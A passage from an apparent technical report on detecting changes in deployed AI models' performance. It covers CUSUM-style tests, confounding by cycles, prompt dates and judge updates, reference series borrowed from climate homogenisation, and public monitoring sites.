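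Dates are equally uncertain with so few points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, but this was based on only six models. A 2026 update with more tasks confirmed the speed-up. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* estimated when the slope had changed. The median estimate was April 2024, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. That whole range is before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which many people would have guessed was the cause.

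METR's latest analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up research at one company. It found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and METR's range for the overall speed-up in capabilities as about 1.3 to 3 times. Even the low end is well above no change, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the full analysis.

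Readers of the report soon proposed other ways to fit the same scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, accepts METR's case against a jump alone, but also finds a good fit with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In that version, part of the gain comes from a single larger model and less of it from a faster pace, which would matter for any forecast.

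Combining several companies in one series can also create a misleading break. In a comment on METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the industry-wide speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025, and its models later took the lead. On this reading, each company sped up once, and the second change may reflect the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic a year later. METR thinks AI assistance with research probably caused much of the recent gain, though it found no decisive evidence. Both explanations predict a steeper slope after late 2025, so the slope alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

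For ten evenly spaced models with a change halfway through, the formulas above imply that an analyst who already knows the date of the change and the amount of scatter can detect a jump of about 1.8 times the typical scatter around the trend. The jump has to be about 3.5 times the scatter before the analyst can distinguish it from steady progress along a straight line. Uneven spacing can make this harder. If a company releases nothing for eight months and the next model scores much higher, a sudden jump and a steady climb during the gap fit the scores equally well.

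## Can a break be told apart from daily, weekly and yearly cycles?

A fall in a metric may also be the downward half of a cycle. Suppose the true pass rate swings 3.5 points either side of 58% over a year, and the team collects a 60-day baseline around the peak. The baseline will be about 61.4%. Six months later the true rate will be 54.5%, nearly 7 points lower, and the usual CUSUM will almost certainly have raised an alarm. The fall is real, but the rate will rise again over the next six months without any fix.

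### How much of a step a cycle explains

The previous section calculated how well a straight line imitates a step of size Δ halfway through a record, which has a variance of Δ²/4. The same calculation works for a wave. If the record is exactly one period long, the best-fitting sine wave has an amplitude of 2Δ/π, or about 0.64Δ. A wave's variance is half its squared amplitude, so the share of the step that it explains is

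[(2Δ/π)²/2] / (Δ²/4) = 8/π² ≈ 81%

This is slightly more than the 75% for a straight line. Only the remaining 19% can show that the change was a step.

For a yearly cycle, the share depends on how much of a year the record covers. The table is for a 4-point step halfway through the record, on a known date, in the running example. It gives the signal in standard errors, and the team again needs 2.8 for 80% power:

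| Length of record | Share of the step that a yearly wave explains | Signal if the team rules out a cycle | Signal if it allows for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 81% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 87% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 81% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 9% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 2 years | 0% | 7.7 | 7.7 |

With a few months of data, the team can't exclude a yearly cycle. Going from six months to nine barely helps, because the wave also becomes a better imitation of the step. The signal rises sharply in the second year, when the cycle would have to repeat and the step would not. (If the step is not in the middle, a yearly wave can still explain up to 29% of it in a two-year record.)

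These figures assume that the cycle is a sine wave. If it can have any shape, it might stay at 58% from January to June and at 51% from July to December. A single year of data can't distinguish this from a permanent step on 1 July. The first evidence to separate them comes the following January, when a cycle would return to 58%. The team needs two full cycles before it can compare every date with the same date a year earlier.

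Daily and weekly cycles cause much less trouble than yearly ones. A 100-day record contains 14 weeks, and a weekly wave explains less than 1% of a step in the middle of the record. The team has to take the period from outside the data, such as from people's working hours. If the team searches over all periods instead, it can usually find a wave about as long as the record that resembles the step.

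### Fitting the level, the step and the cycle together

The usual solution is to estimate everything in one model:

y_t = μ + Δs_t + a sin(2πt/P) + b cos(2πt/P) + e_t

Here y_t is the pass rate on day t, μ is the level before the step, and s_t is 0 before the step and 1 after it. P is the known period. The sine and cosine together make a wave of amplitude √(a² + b²) that can peak on any date. The noise e_t is autocorrelated, as in the earlier simple model, so that a run of bad weeks isn't mistaken for a cycle or a step.

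The team adds one sine and cosine pair for each cycle it suspects. A cycle of period P with a sharper shape needs more pairs, with periods of P/2, P/3 and so on. For daily results, three pairs with periods of 7, 3.5 and 2.33 days can reproduce any weekly pattern, which is the same as giving each day of the week its own average.

If the date of the step is unknown, the team fits the model for every candidate date, keeps the best fit, and applies the higher threshold that any search requires. It should also fit the model without the step and without the cycle, and compare the scores. Subtracting an estimated cycle first and then searching the remainder for a step is riskier, because in a short record the fitted cycle will already have absorbed most of the step.

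Lu, Lund and Lee built a version of this model for temperature records in *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem*. It gives each calendar month its own average and adds a linear trend, any number of steps, and correlated noise. The noise can also differ by month, because winter temperatures in their data varied much more than summer temperatures. The twelve averages, twelve variances and twelve correlations add up to 36 parameters, not counting the trend or steps. They assume that the length of the cycle is known and that the record contains a whole number of cycles, and they require at least one full cycle between steps.

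Lu, Lund and Lee score each set of breaks by minimum description length. They search for the best set with a genetic algorithm, because the exact search described earlier handles each segment separately, and here all the segments share the same monthly averages. The algorithm starts with random sets of break dates, combines pairs of sets, favouring those that score well, and occasionally makes a random change. It stops when the best score no longer improves.

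The method needs large steps. In 1,000 simulated series, each with six steps in a century of monthly data, it found the right number of steps 59% of the time when the steps were twice the standard deviation of the noise. When the steps were only as large as the standard deviation, it did so less than 1% of the time and found 2.7 steps on average. One likely reason is that leaving a step out of the model makes the noise look more correlated, and that correlation then accounts for part of the step.

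The method found two steps in real temperatures from Tuscaloosa, Alabama, for 1901 to 2000. The first was in April 1939, a month after the weather station moved, and the second was in July 1957, about a year after another move. It missed recorded changes in 1921 and 1987. For daily data, where a yearly cycle would need 365 separate averages, Lu, Lund and Lee suggest using a few sine and cosine terms instead.

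### Which hours and days to test

A team that tests at the same hour every day can't detect a daily cycle. Suppose the true pass rate is 61% at 3 am, 55% at 3 pm and 58% on average. A test at 3 am gives results around 61% every night, and the 3-point difference from the average becomes part of the level μ.

Running the test at the same time every day does no harm if the team only wants to know whether the model has changed, and it removes a source of variation. But the 61% pass rate measured at 3 am is not the rate that daytime users get. And if someone moves the test from 3 am to 9 am, the pass rate drops by 3 points and stays there, although neither the model nor the service has changed.

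Testing at intervals that don't match the length of a day can make a daily cycle look like a slower one. If tests start 25 hours apart, each runs an hour later in the day than the one before, and the schedule returns to its original hour after 25 days. The results then show a 25-day cycle that doesn't exist in the service, an effect called aliasing.

The team can estimate the average over the whole day by spreading its 50 tasks across 24 hours, about two an hour. It should also rotate the tasks so that the hard ones don't always run at the same time of day.

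Averaging over whole weeks removes a weekly cycle. In the invented example from the start, the pass rate was 60% on weekdays and 53% at weekends. Without noise, every seven-day average would be exactly 58%. A ten-day average would still vary between 57.2% and 58.6%, because it contains between two and four weekend days.

### Do hosted models have cycles?

Demand for hosted models has a daily cycle. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to hosted open-weight models and found that they were lowest at about 6 to 8 am and highest at about 3 to 4 pm. Weekday traffic was more concentrated than weekend traffic.

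Load affects a model's speed, but not necessarily the quality of its answers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, while its average scores stayed fairly stable.

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides the main evidence for a cycle in quality. The paper suggests that a busy provider may save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed copy of the model, which could lower quality at peak times.

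Tschisgale and Wulff gave a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question had four statements about batteries and bulbs, and each correct decision to accept or reject a statement scored a quarter of a point. The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632, with no significant linear trend. Tschisgale and Wulff then measured how much of the variance cycles of different lengths explained. Six cycle lengths passed their significance threshold: 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together, these cycles explained 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages.

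The threshold was too low for a search over about 87 frequencies. The researchers shuffled the series 1,000 times to destroy any cycle, and set the threshold for each frequency at the level that 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. At that level, about four frequencies would pass by chance in a series with no cycle. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 27% of the time. By the researchers' figures, each peak explains about 3.4% of the variance, so four chance peaks would account for about 14 of the 20 percentage points.

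A cycle of that size is unlikely because sampling noise appears to explain most of the variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The published figures imply a variance of 0.0069 for the whole series. Real changes over time therefore account for perhaps 3% of that variance, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

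There is some evidence for a weaker cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce peaks near 7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours. Two of the six peaks, at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours, closely match these periods. If they had fixed those four periods before seeing the data, two or more of them would pass by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

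The other peaks fit less well. The study attributes the 30.9-hour peak to a 28-hour wave blurred by the limited resolution of the analysis, but such blurring should produce larger values at the frequencies in between. It explains the 9.6-hour peak as a by-product of a 12-hour rhythm, with expected periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but its formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours. With only one question and one model, the study shows that a weak cycle is possible, but it doesn't establish one that explains a fifth of the variance.

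Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that timing had almost no effect. They compared seven chatbot products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the matching APIs, and checked whether the time of collection was a source of error. Using 50,173 answers with recorded times, they controlled for the question and the means of access, then estimated a separate average for each hour. For every model, the hour explained at most 0.11% of the variance within questions, and the day of the week at most 0.04%.

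The 0.11% is probably a share of the total variance, which includes differences between questions. It converts roughly to at most about 0.5% of the variance within questions. That is about what chance would produce, because each model had only about 7,000 answers, and fitting 24 hourly averages to that many would explain at least 0.3% of pure noise.

Tschisgale and Wulff's 20% figure is for averages of ten answers. Single answers have ten times the variance, so the same cycle would explain about 2% of it. An hourly effect that large would have stood out clearly in Wang and colleagues' data.

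Their check is much weaker for weekly cycles, because they ran most of the benchmarks for each model over a week or less. Their result makes large daily cycles across providers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a cycle in GPT-4o in autumn 2025, because they tested newer models on different questions.

A team can look for a weekly cycle in its own results by comparing weekdays with weekends. In the running example, the standard error of this difference after w weeks is 7 × √(1/(5w) + 1/(2w)) points. The team therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.7 points after 12 weeks, or 2.3 points after a year. If a difference appears, the team should check that it has the same direction and size in later weeks, because a chance pattern usually doesn't repeat.

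### The date in the prompt

The calendar can also affect a model directly, because many models receive the current date in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. The idea that this might cause seasonal behaviour dates from December 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to CIO Dive. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

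Rob Lynch tested this "winter break" theory on GPT-4 Turbo. Willison reported that Lynch sent the same coding request 477 times with a system prompt that gave the month as May, and 477 times with one that gave it as December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, a fall of about 5% (p < 0.0000003).

Some users had trouble reproducing the result. Matei Zaharia, a co-author of the 2023 study of GPT-4's behaviour, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could be due to chance. Ian Arawjo of Harvard objected that answer lengths are not normally distributed, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. This objection matters less than it seems because averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed for most distributions of length.

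More seriously, Lynch tested only one request and two months. Even if the difference was real, it shows only that the model reacted to a word in its prompt. A yearly cycle would have to appear across many requests and follow the seasons.

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of the date much more thoroughly. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, varying only the date in the system prompt. It used nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers came from the date.

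Between two ordinary dates, the answers to a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. Accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points, because most switches cancelled out. One model, SmolLM3, switched on 20.5% of coding problems, while its score changed by 3.5 points. No model's accuracy was significantly lower on an ordinary date than on the baseline date.

Moving the date forward by one day flipped the result on a median of 4.3% of questions, about the same as changing the number of requests the server processed together. For a fixed set of 50 tasks, that is about two tasks a night. A team that counts flips should measure its normal flip rate by comparing runs from different days, because runs on the same day share a date and would miss this effect.

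The date could in principle cause a cycle or a step in a model's output. For the two Llama models, the month mattered most, and January dates moved the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as a typical date did. The year mattered most for Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so their output could shift on 1 January with no change to the model. These are changes in word probabilities and may not affect a pass rate.

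*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in accuracy by running nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between the best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on school mathematics, with a maximum of 14. These gaps are large partly because they compare the extremes of a whole year. If scores were normally distributed, the best and worst dates would be about six standard deviations apart, so a 7.8-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

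On the multiple-choice tests, no dates were good or bad for models in general. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models, or one model on two tests, both scores were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. They conclude that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset. The date is therefore an unlikely cause if several models get worse on the same night.

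Their results don't rule out a slow pattern in an individual model. They measured the correlation between date and accuracy for 27 combinations of model and test. The median was 0.02, but values ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With a year of independent scores, this correlation would rarely go beyond ±0.1 by chance, so a few combinations may have drifted. The correlation measures only a steady rise or fall and could miss a cycle that returned to its starting point by December.

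### Separating the date from the server load

In a nightly test, the date and the server load change together. To separate their effects, the team can run the same tasks twice at the same hour each night, once with today's date in the system prompt and once with a fixed date. If only the results with today's date shift, the date caused the shift. If both sets shift, the cause is in the model, the server or the test itself.

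A team that runs a model on its own hardware can set the date in the template, the code that formats each request. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixed the date by default. Some templates behave unexpectedly. The one for Llama 3.1, for example, gives the date as 26 July 2024 unless the user supplies another.

The provider of a hosted model may add the date to its input, where customers can't change it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-5.1, on seven days in December 2025. They ran each of three tests twice a day, and the two scores were always identical. Between days, the scores differed by up to 4 points. This points to the date as the cause, because load would probably also have varied between runs on the same day. However, any other overnight change at OpenAI would produce the same pattern.

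A more precise version of this test would compare runs just before and just after midnight on the provider's clock, when the date changes but the load hardly does. Repeating this over many nights would show how much the date alone adds to the noise.

If users' requests carry today's date, a model could start to behave differently for them when a new month or year begins. A series with a fixed date would not show this change.

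## Did the model change, or the way it was measured?

A change-point alarm shows that the numbers have changed, but not why. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) make this point about surgery in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. A CUSUM can signal that more patients have died than expected, but someone still has to find the cause. When a deployed model's score shifts, the cause may lie in the test used to score it or in the requests that users send.

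### What else can move a score

The smallest cause of a shift is an edit to a single task. Suppose someone tightens the check on one of the team's 50 fixed tasks, and a model that always passed it now always fails. The pass rate drops permanently by 2 percentage points. Detecting the drop reliably from the nightly totals takes about three weeks, but it shows up in the task's own results within days.

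The testing software sends each task to the model, runs any tools the model calls and extracts the answer, and each of these steps affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of software tasks with one standard testing program and 55.4% with Claude Code. Updating a testing program will usually change the score less than switching to another, but even a new time limit can lower it by a few points. According to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), the same model's score on the same questions can also depend on the software that runs the model, because these programs format prompts and process answers differently.

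If a judge model does the grading, its provider may update it, and the new version may score the same answers differently. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, had newer GPT and Gemini judges regrade stored answers, and they consistently gave lower scores than the original judges had. Newer versions can also be more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

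Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. A series of scores from such a judge would shift once and then become very steady. The scores would barely change if the tested model got worse, and the lack of alarms would be easy to mistake for stable performance.

### How climate scientists separate the station from the weather

Climate scientists call the removal of such artefacts homogenisation. They first check the station's log for changes such as a move or a new thermometer. Many logs are incomplete, so they also subtract neighbouring stations' readings from the station's own. Neighbouring stations share most of their weather, so the subtraction largely cancels it, and a break in the difference probably comes from a change at one of the stations.

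Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, automated this for thousands of US stations:

1. For each station, choose about 40 well-correlated neighbours from the nearest 100, and subtract each neighbour's monthly temperatures from the station's own.
2. Search every difference series for breaks with SNHT.
3. Use BIC to check whether each apparent break looks more like a step, a trend or a mixture.
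4. Find the station responsible. A break in A − B could come from either station, so count it against both. The station with the most counts on one date takes the blame, and its neighbours' counts for that date go down. Repeat until no station has more than one count on any date.
5. Merge dates that are too close to tell apart. If the log records an event in that window, use its date.
6. Estimate the size of the break from several neighbours. If the estimates clearly differ from zero, correct the record by their median.

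The method found two breaks in the maximum temperatures for Chula Vista, California, and both matched logged station moves, in January 1982 and April 1985.

The older approach subtracts an average of the neighbours and attributes every break to the target station. Menne and Williams simulated an unbroken target whose five neighbours each had two breaks. The pairwise method correctly found no break in the target 95% of the time, and the older approach never did. But with only five neighbours, the pairwise method missed more of the real breaks than the older approach, and it needed at least seven to match it.

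In longer simulations, it found 67% of the breaks. About 7% of its detections were false when all the artefacts were steps, and 20% when some were gradual. Gradual changes that lasted two years or less were almost impossible to tell from steps.

Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, ran 100 variants of the method on eight simulated US networks. Thorne designed the errors and hid them from the other two until they had finished. The method did not make error-free data worse. When the errors were biased in one direction, every variant moved the national trend towards the truth, but usually not far enough, because it missed many small breaks. In the real US data, the median variant raised the estimated warming trend in maximum temperatures for 1979–2010 from 0.11°C to 0.24°C per decade. Measurement artefacts can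 therefore be as large as the change researchers want to measure.

Guijarro, López and colleagues compared several correction programs on simulated data in *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*. In one realistic test, the typical error was 0.82°C before correction and 0.45°C after the pairwise method. The best program, ACMANT, reduced it to 0.28°C, while a program that examined each station on its own raised it to 1.11°C. The pairwise methods did best when most stations shifted in the same direction within a few years. But if every station shifts by the same amount on the same date, the differences between stations don't change, and any method that relies on those differences will treat the shift as a real change in climate.

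### A reference series for a hosted model

A team that monitors a hosted model can use the same subtraction but interpret the result the opposite way. Climate scientists treat a shift at every station as real and a shift at only one as an artefact. For the team, a shift in every model's score suggests that the measurement changed, while a shift in only one model's score suggests that the model itself did.

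The reference series comes from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on the team's own hardware. Each night, the team gives it the same 50 tasks as the hosted model, using the same testing software and the same judge to decide which answers pass. The hosted model's provider can't change the reference model. The team has to freeze the reference model's set-up, including the date in its system prompt, because small differences in hardware or software libraries can change even a fixed model's output, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

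These are invented pass rates, in per cent, with the noise taken out:

| What happens | Hosted model | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| The judge becomes stricter | 51 | 43 | 8 |
| The hosted model gets worse | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| The judge becomes stricter and the hosted model improves | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| The judge becomes stricter about the hosted model's style only | 51 | 50 | 1 |

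The hosted model's score falls to 51% whether the judge becomes stricter or the model gets worse, but the gap changes only in the second case. If the judge becomes stricter and the model improves enough to offset it, the hosted model's score does not change, but the gap nearly doubles.

Subtraction adds noise. If two series have the same standard error σ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

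2σ²(1 − ρ)

which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above ½. Neighbouring weather stations easily meet this condition: in the US network, nine in ten pairs have a correlation of at least 0.8. Two models' nightly scores may have almost none. With independent errors of 7 points each, the gap has a standard error of 9.9 points. A CUSUM retuned for this takes about 18 days to detect a 7-point fall, instead of 10, at the same false-alarm rate. With the fixed task set and its 3.2-point error, the delay rises from about three days to five.

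If the team draws new tasks every night, it should give both models the same ones, so that an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. If the new tasks have the same mix of certain and uncertain results as the fixed set, and both models find the same tasks hard, the correlation between the two scores is 0.79. The gap between them then has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 7 points for the hosted series alone.

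The team can also keep its ordinary CUSUM on the hosted series and check the reference only after an alarm. If a stricter judge caused a 7-point fall ten days ago, the reference's average since then should be about three standard errors low. This approach avoids the extra delay but misses model and measurement changes that cancel each other out, so a second CUSUM on the gap is still useful.

The reference model can also break. If a new graphics driver lowers only the reference model's score, the results look as though the judge became stricter and the hosted model improved. A second reference model on another machine would distinguish the two cases, because its score would fall only if the judge had become stricter.

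### What the reference cannot separate

A new model and a fault in the provider's serving software both move only the hosted series, so the gap doesn't show which one occurred.

Comparing a hosted model's scores with a reference model's also can't show whether the hosted model got worse or the judge started scoring its style lower. A judge update can move two models' scores in opposite directions. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge, scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for the weakest third of proposals and rose by 0.43 for the strongest third. If the reference model is weak and the hosted model is strong, a similar update would widen the gap between their scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, even though neither model had changed. A reference model of similar ability reduces this problem, but its style will still differ.

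The team can save some of the hosted model's answers from the baseline period and have the current judge regrade them regularly. The answers can't change, so a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge, including any new tendency to mark down that model's style. Regrading doesn't reveal changes to the testing software that take effect before grading, such as a shorter time limit. It also doesn't show how the judge treats a new style that the model gains in an update, so people then have to grade a sample themselves.

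*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns regrading into a sequential test. For every five new answers, the judge regrades one of 200 stored answers that already have human grades. One betting test monitors the product's scores, and another monitors the difference between the judge's grades and the human ones. If the second test raises an alarm before the first does, or within 300 answers after the first alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge.

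Li gave the judge a stricter prompt partway through simulated streams of answers. The method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but Li still counted "judge" as the right verdict, so a team that gets this verdict still needs to check the product separately. With only 50 stored answers, regraded a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed an artificial shift in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product's alarm came long before the judge's.

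If the team knows about a judge update in advance, it can compare the two versions before switching. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 gradings of a varied set of texts and three checks, in order:

- If most scores bunch at one value, don't use the new judge.
- If the texts change order by more than repeated runs of one judge would explain, regrade the old record or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level has moved, convert the old scores to the new scale.

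A small comparison can give the wrong size for the shift. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 proposals in the first check, but by 0.73 on a larger set. Keeping every raw answer is safer, because the new judge can then regrade the whole record, which is 5,000 answers for 100 days of the running example.

### When users ask for different things

A team that scores real user requests has no fixed set of tasks. In the example near the start, a model's success rate dropped from 58% to 52% only because users sent more hard requests. With 50 scored requests a day, the usual CUSUM would raise an alarm about two weeks later, although the model had not changed.

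The risk-adjusted CUSUM of Steiner and colleagues compares each outcome with the result expected for that case. Let p be the expected chance of failure on a request, given its difficulty. The odds of failure are then p/(1 − p), and the test looks for a change that multiplies these odds by R. After such a change, the chance of failure is Rp/(1 − p + Rp). The log-likelihood ratios are therefore

- for a failure: log[R/(1 − p + Rp)]
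- for a success: log[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

The sum resets at zero and has a threshold, as usual. A fall in the success rate from 58% to 51% multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.33, which gives these weights:

| Request | Expected failure rate | Failure adds | Success subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A failure on an easy request counts for nearly twice as much as one on a hard request. If the model hasn't changed, easy and hard requests both lower the sum on average, so a shift from easy requests to hard ones no longer pushes the sum towards the threshold.

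Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years to estimate how a patient's risk of death depended on a standard score. The risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The ordinary CUSUM signalled that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

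A simpler chart adds up actual deaths minus expected deaths. When both charts were set to give one false alarm per 9,600 patients, the simpler chart took 485 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the risk-adjusted CUSUM took 215. In simulations by Woodall and Steiner, reported in *Debate*, the risk-adjusted CUSUM also performed better than a widely used version of the simpler chart.

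The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of difficulty. Steiner and colleagues warn that their risk score left out some factors, such as lung disease, partly because surgeons could exaggerate them to make their results look better. If requests to a language model became harder in a way the team's categories don't capture, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm. If another model sorts the requests by difficulty, an update to that model can also shift the expected rates. The threshold also depends on the mix of cases, so the team has to calculate it from its own logs.

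### Old and new versions side by side

When a provider announces a new version, the team can often run both versions for a while. Climate scientists rarely can, because few stations took overlapping measurements when their instruments changed, as Williams and colleagues note. An overlap removes the effects of the judge, the tasks and the calendar from the comparison, provided they affect both versions equally. If each version runs 50 tasks a day for 30 days and the errors are independent, the difference between the versions has a standard error of 1.8 points. With the fixed set of tasks, the standard error is 0.8 points.

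The team must then choose a baseline for the new version. If it resets the baseline at every release, it can miss a slow decline. Suppose monthly releases each lower the pass rate by one point. A 30-day overlap on newly drawn tasks will seldom detect such a small drop, and each new baseline will include it. After a year, the pass rate has fallen from 58% to 46%, possibly without an alarm. A CUSUM that keeps the original 58% baseline will probably raise an alarm within four months.

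Frequent restarts also leave little time for monitoring. With monthly releases, the next version arrives just as a 30-day baseline is complete.

Keeping the old baseline after a release has the opposite weakness. If a release raises the pass rate to 65% and a later fault lowers it back to 58%, a chart with the original baseline shows nothing unusual. Steiner and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the normal rate after a clear improvement. The team can also run two CUSUMs with slightly higher thresholds, one that restarts at each release to catch sudden faults and one that keeps the original baseline to catch slow decline.

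Adding up the differences from successive overlaps is a poor substitute for comparing directly with the original baseline, because the errors accumulate. If each difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, the total after twelve releases has a standard error of about 6 points. A direct comparison avoids this, but only if the tasks, testing software and judge are unchanged, or the team has corrected for their changes.

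## What have monitors of deployed models caught and missed?

Several groups now test deployed models continuously and publish the results. Developers have also described faults that their own tests missed, so we can ask whether a change-point test would have caught them.

### Seven alerts in 1,332 model-days

AI Stupid Level is a public website that tests models from six companies on coding, reasoning and tool use. Its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* covered 25 models on 8 November 2026. The site runs its coding tests every four hours and the other two once a day. It then applies a Page-Hinkley test to the daily median score in each series. This test is the version of CUSUM that uses a running sum and its lowest value.

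The site's published tolerance δ, which does the same job as the allowance k, is 0.01. Its published threshold λ is 0.30 for coding and reasoning and 0.50 for tool use, where the statistic has to stay above the threshold for three daily runs. These values make sense only if scores run from 0 to 1, so each day adds its shortfall minus one percentage point, and the coding alarm goes off when the total reaches 30 points. A detector needs ten days of data before it can raise an alarm, and it restarts whenever the site changes the test.

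The site measures shortfalls from the average of all results so far, so a lasting drop in scores gradually lowers the baseline. Without noise, a 4-point fall after 60 steady days sets off the alarm on day 12 of the fall. If the same fall comes after only ten steady days, the running total peaks at about 24 points and the alarm never goes off. A 7-point fall after ten steady days sets it off on day 8 of the fall.

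AI Stupid Level's *Measuring change. Informing decisions* (2026) reports that the site's detectors raised seven alerts in 73 days, none of which the site could link to a known event. The detectors covered 1,332 model-days (one model watched for one day is one model-day), so they raised one alert per 190 model-days, or about one every ten days across the whole site. With so few alerts, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 470 model-days per alert. The site withholds the exact constants, and the document describes a different set of coding tasks from the one on the website, so the detectors may have used other settings at the time.

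During those 73 days, the site recorded four changes in the version a provider was serving, none with a confirmed loss of quality. The detectors had no known decline to catch, so their detection rate on real declines is unknown. Some of the seven alerts may have been correct, because a provider can change its service without changing any version number customers see.

The site also reports that a different test caught 22 of 22 artificial falls in score. Every hour, this small "canary" test gives each model two fixed problems, twice each. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, then compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the week before. The canary raises an alarm if the score is at least 12 points lower and the p-value is below 0.01. The site created the artificial falls by replaying old records and lowering the scores from 100 to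 50, and the canary caught them with a median delay of four hours. This confirms that the canary can detect a collapse, but the replay gives no detection rate for a 15-point fall, and the canary raises no alarm for falls smaller than 12 points.

A test that treats every answer as independent can also mistake one ordinary bad day for strong evidence of a change. In an analysis of 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models, scores within a day had a standard deviation of 2.80 points, but the daily medians had one of 8.43. If the day made no difference, medians of 24 such scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. AI Stupid Level lists several possible causes, including the mix of tasks, missing results and changes to its own methods. Zhu and Zhang, however, found almost no extra variation between days in their rankings. Because the results differ, a team has to measure this variation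 on its own tests.

AI Stupid Level also promotes a related product, the Smart Router, which picks a model for each request and ranks models with an open alarm last. The site therefore has an interest in people worrying about silent declines, although on 8 November it reported that none of its detectors had fired.

### MarginLab's alert of January 2026

MarginLab runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 software tasks a day, so its tracker closely resembles the running example. In late January 2026 it reported a statistically significant fall in the pass rate, from 58% to 54% over 655 runs.

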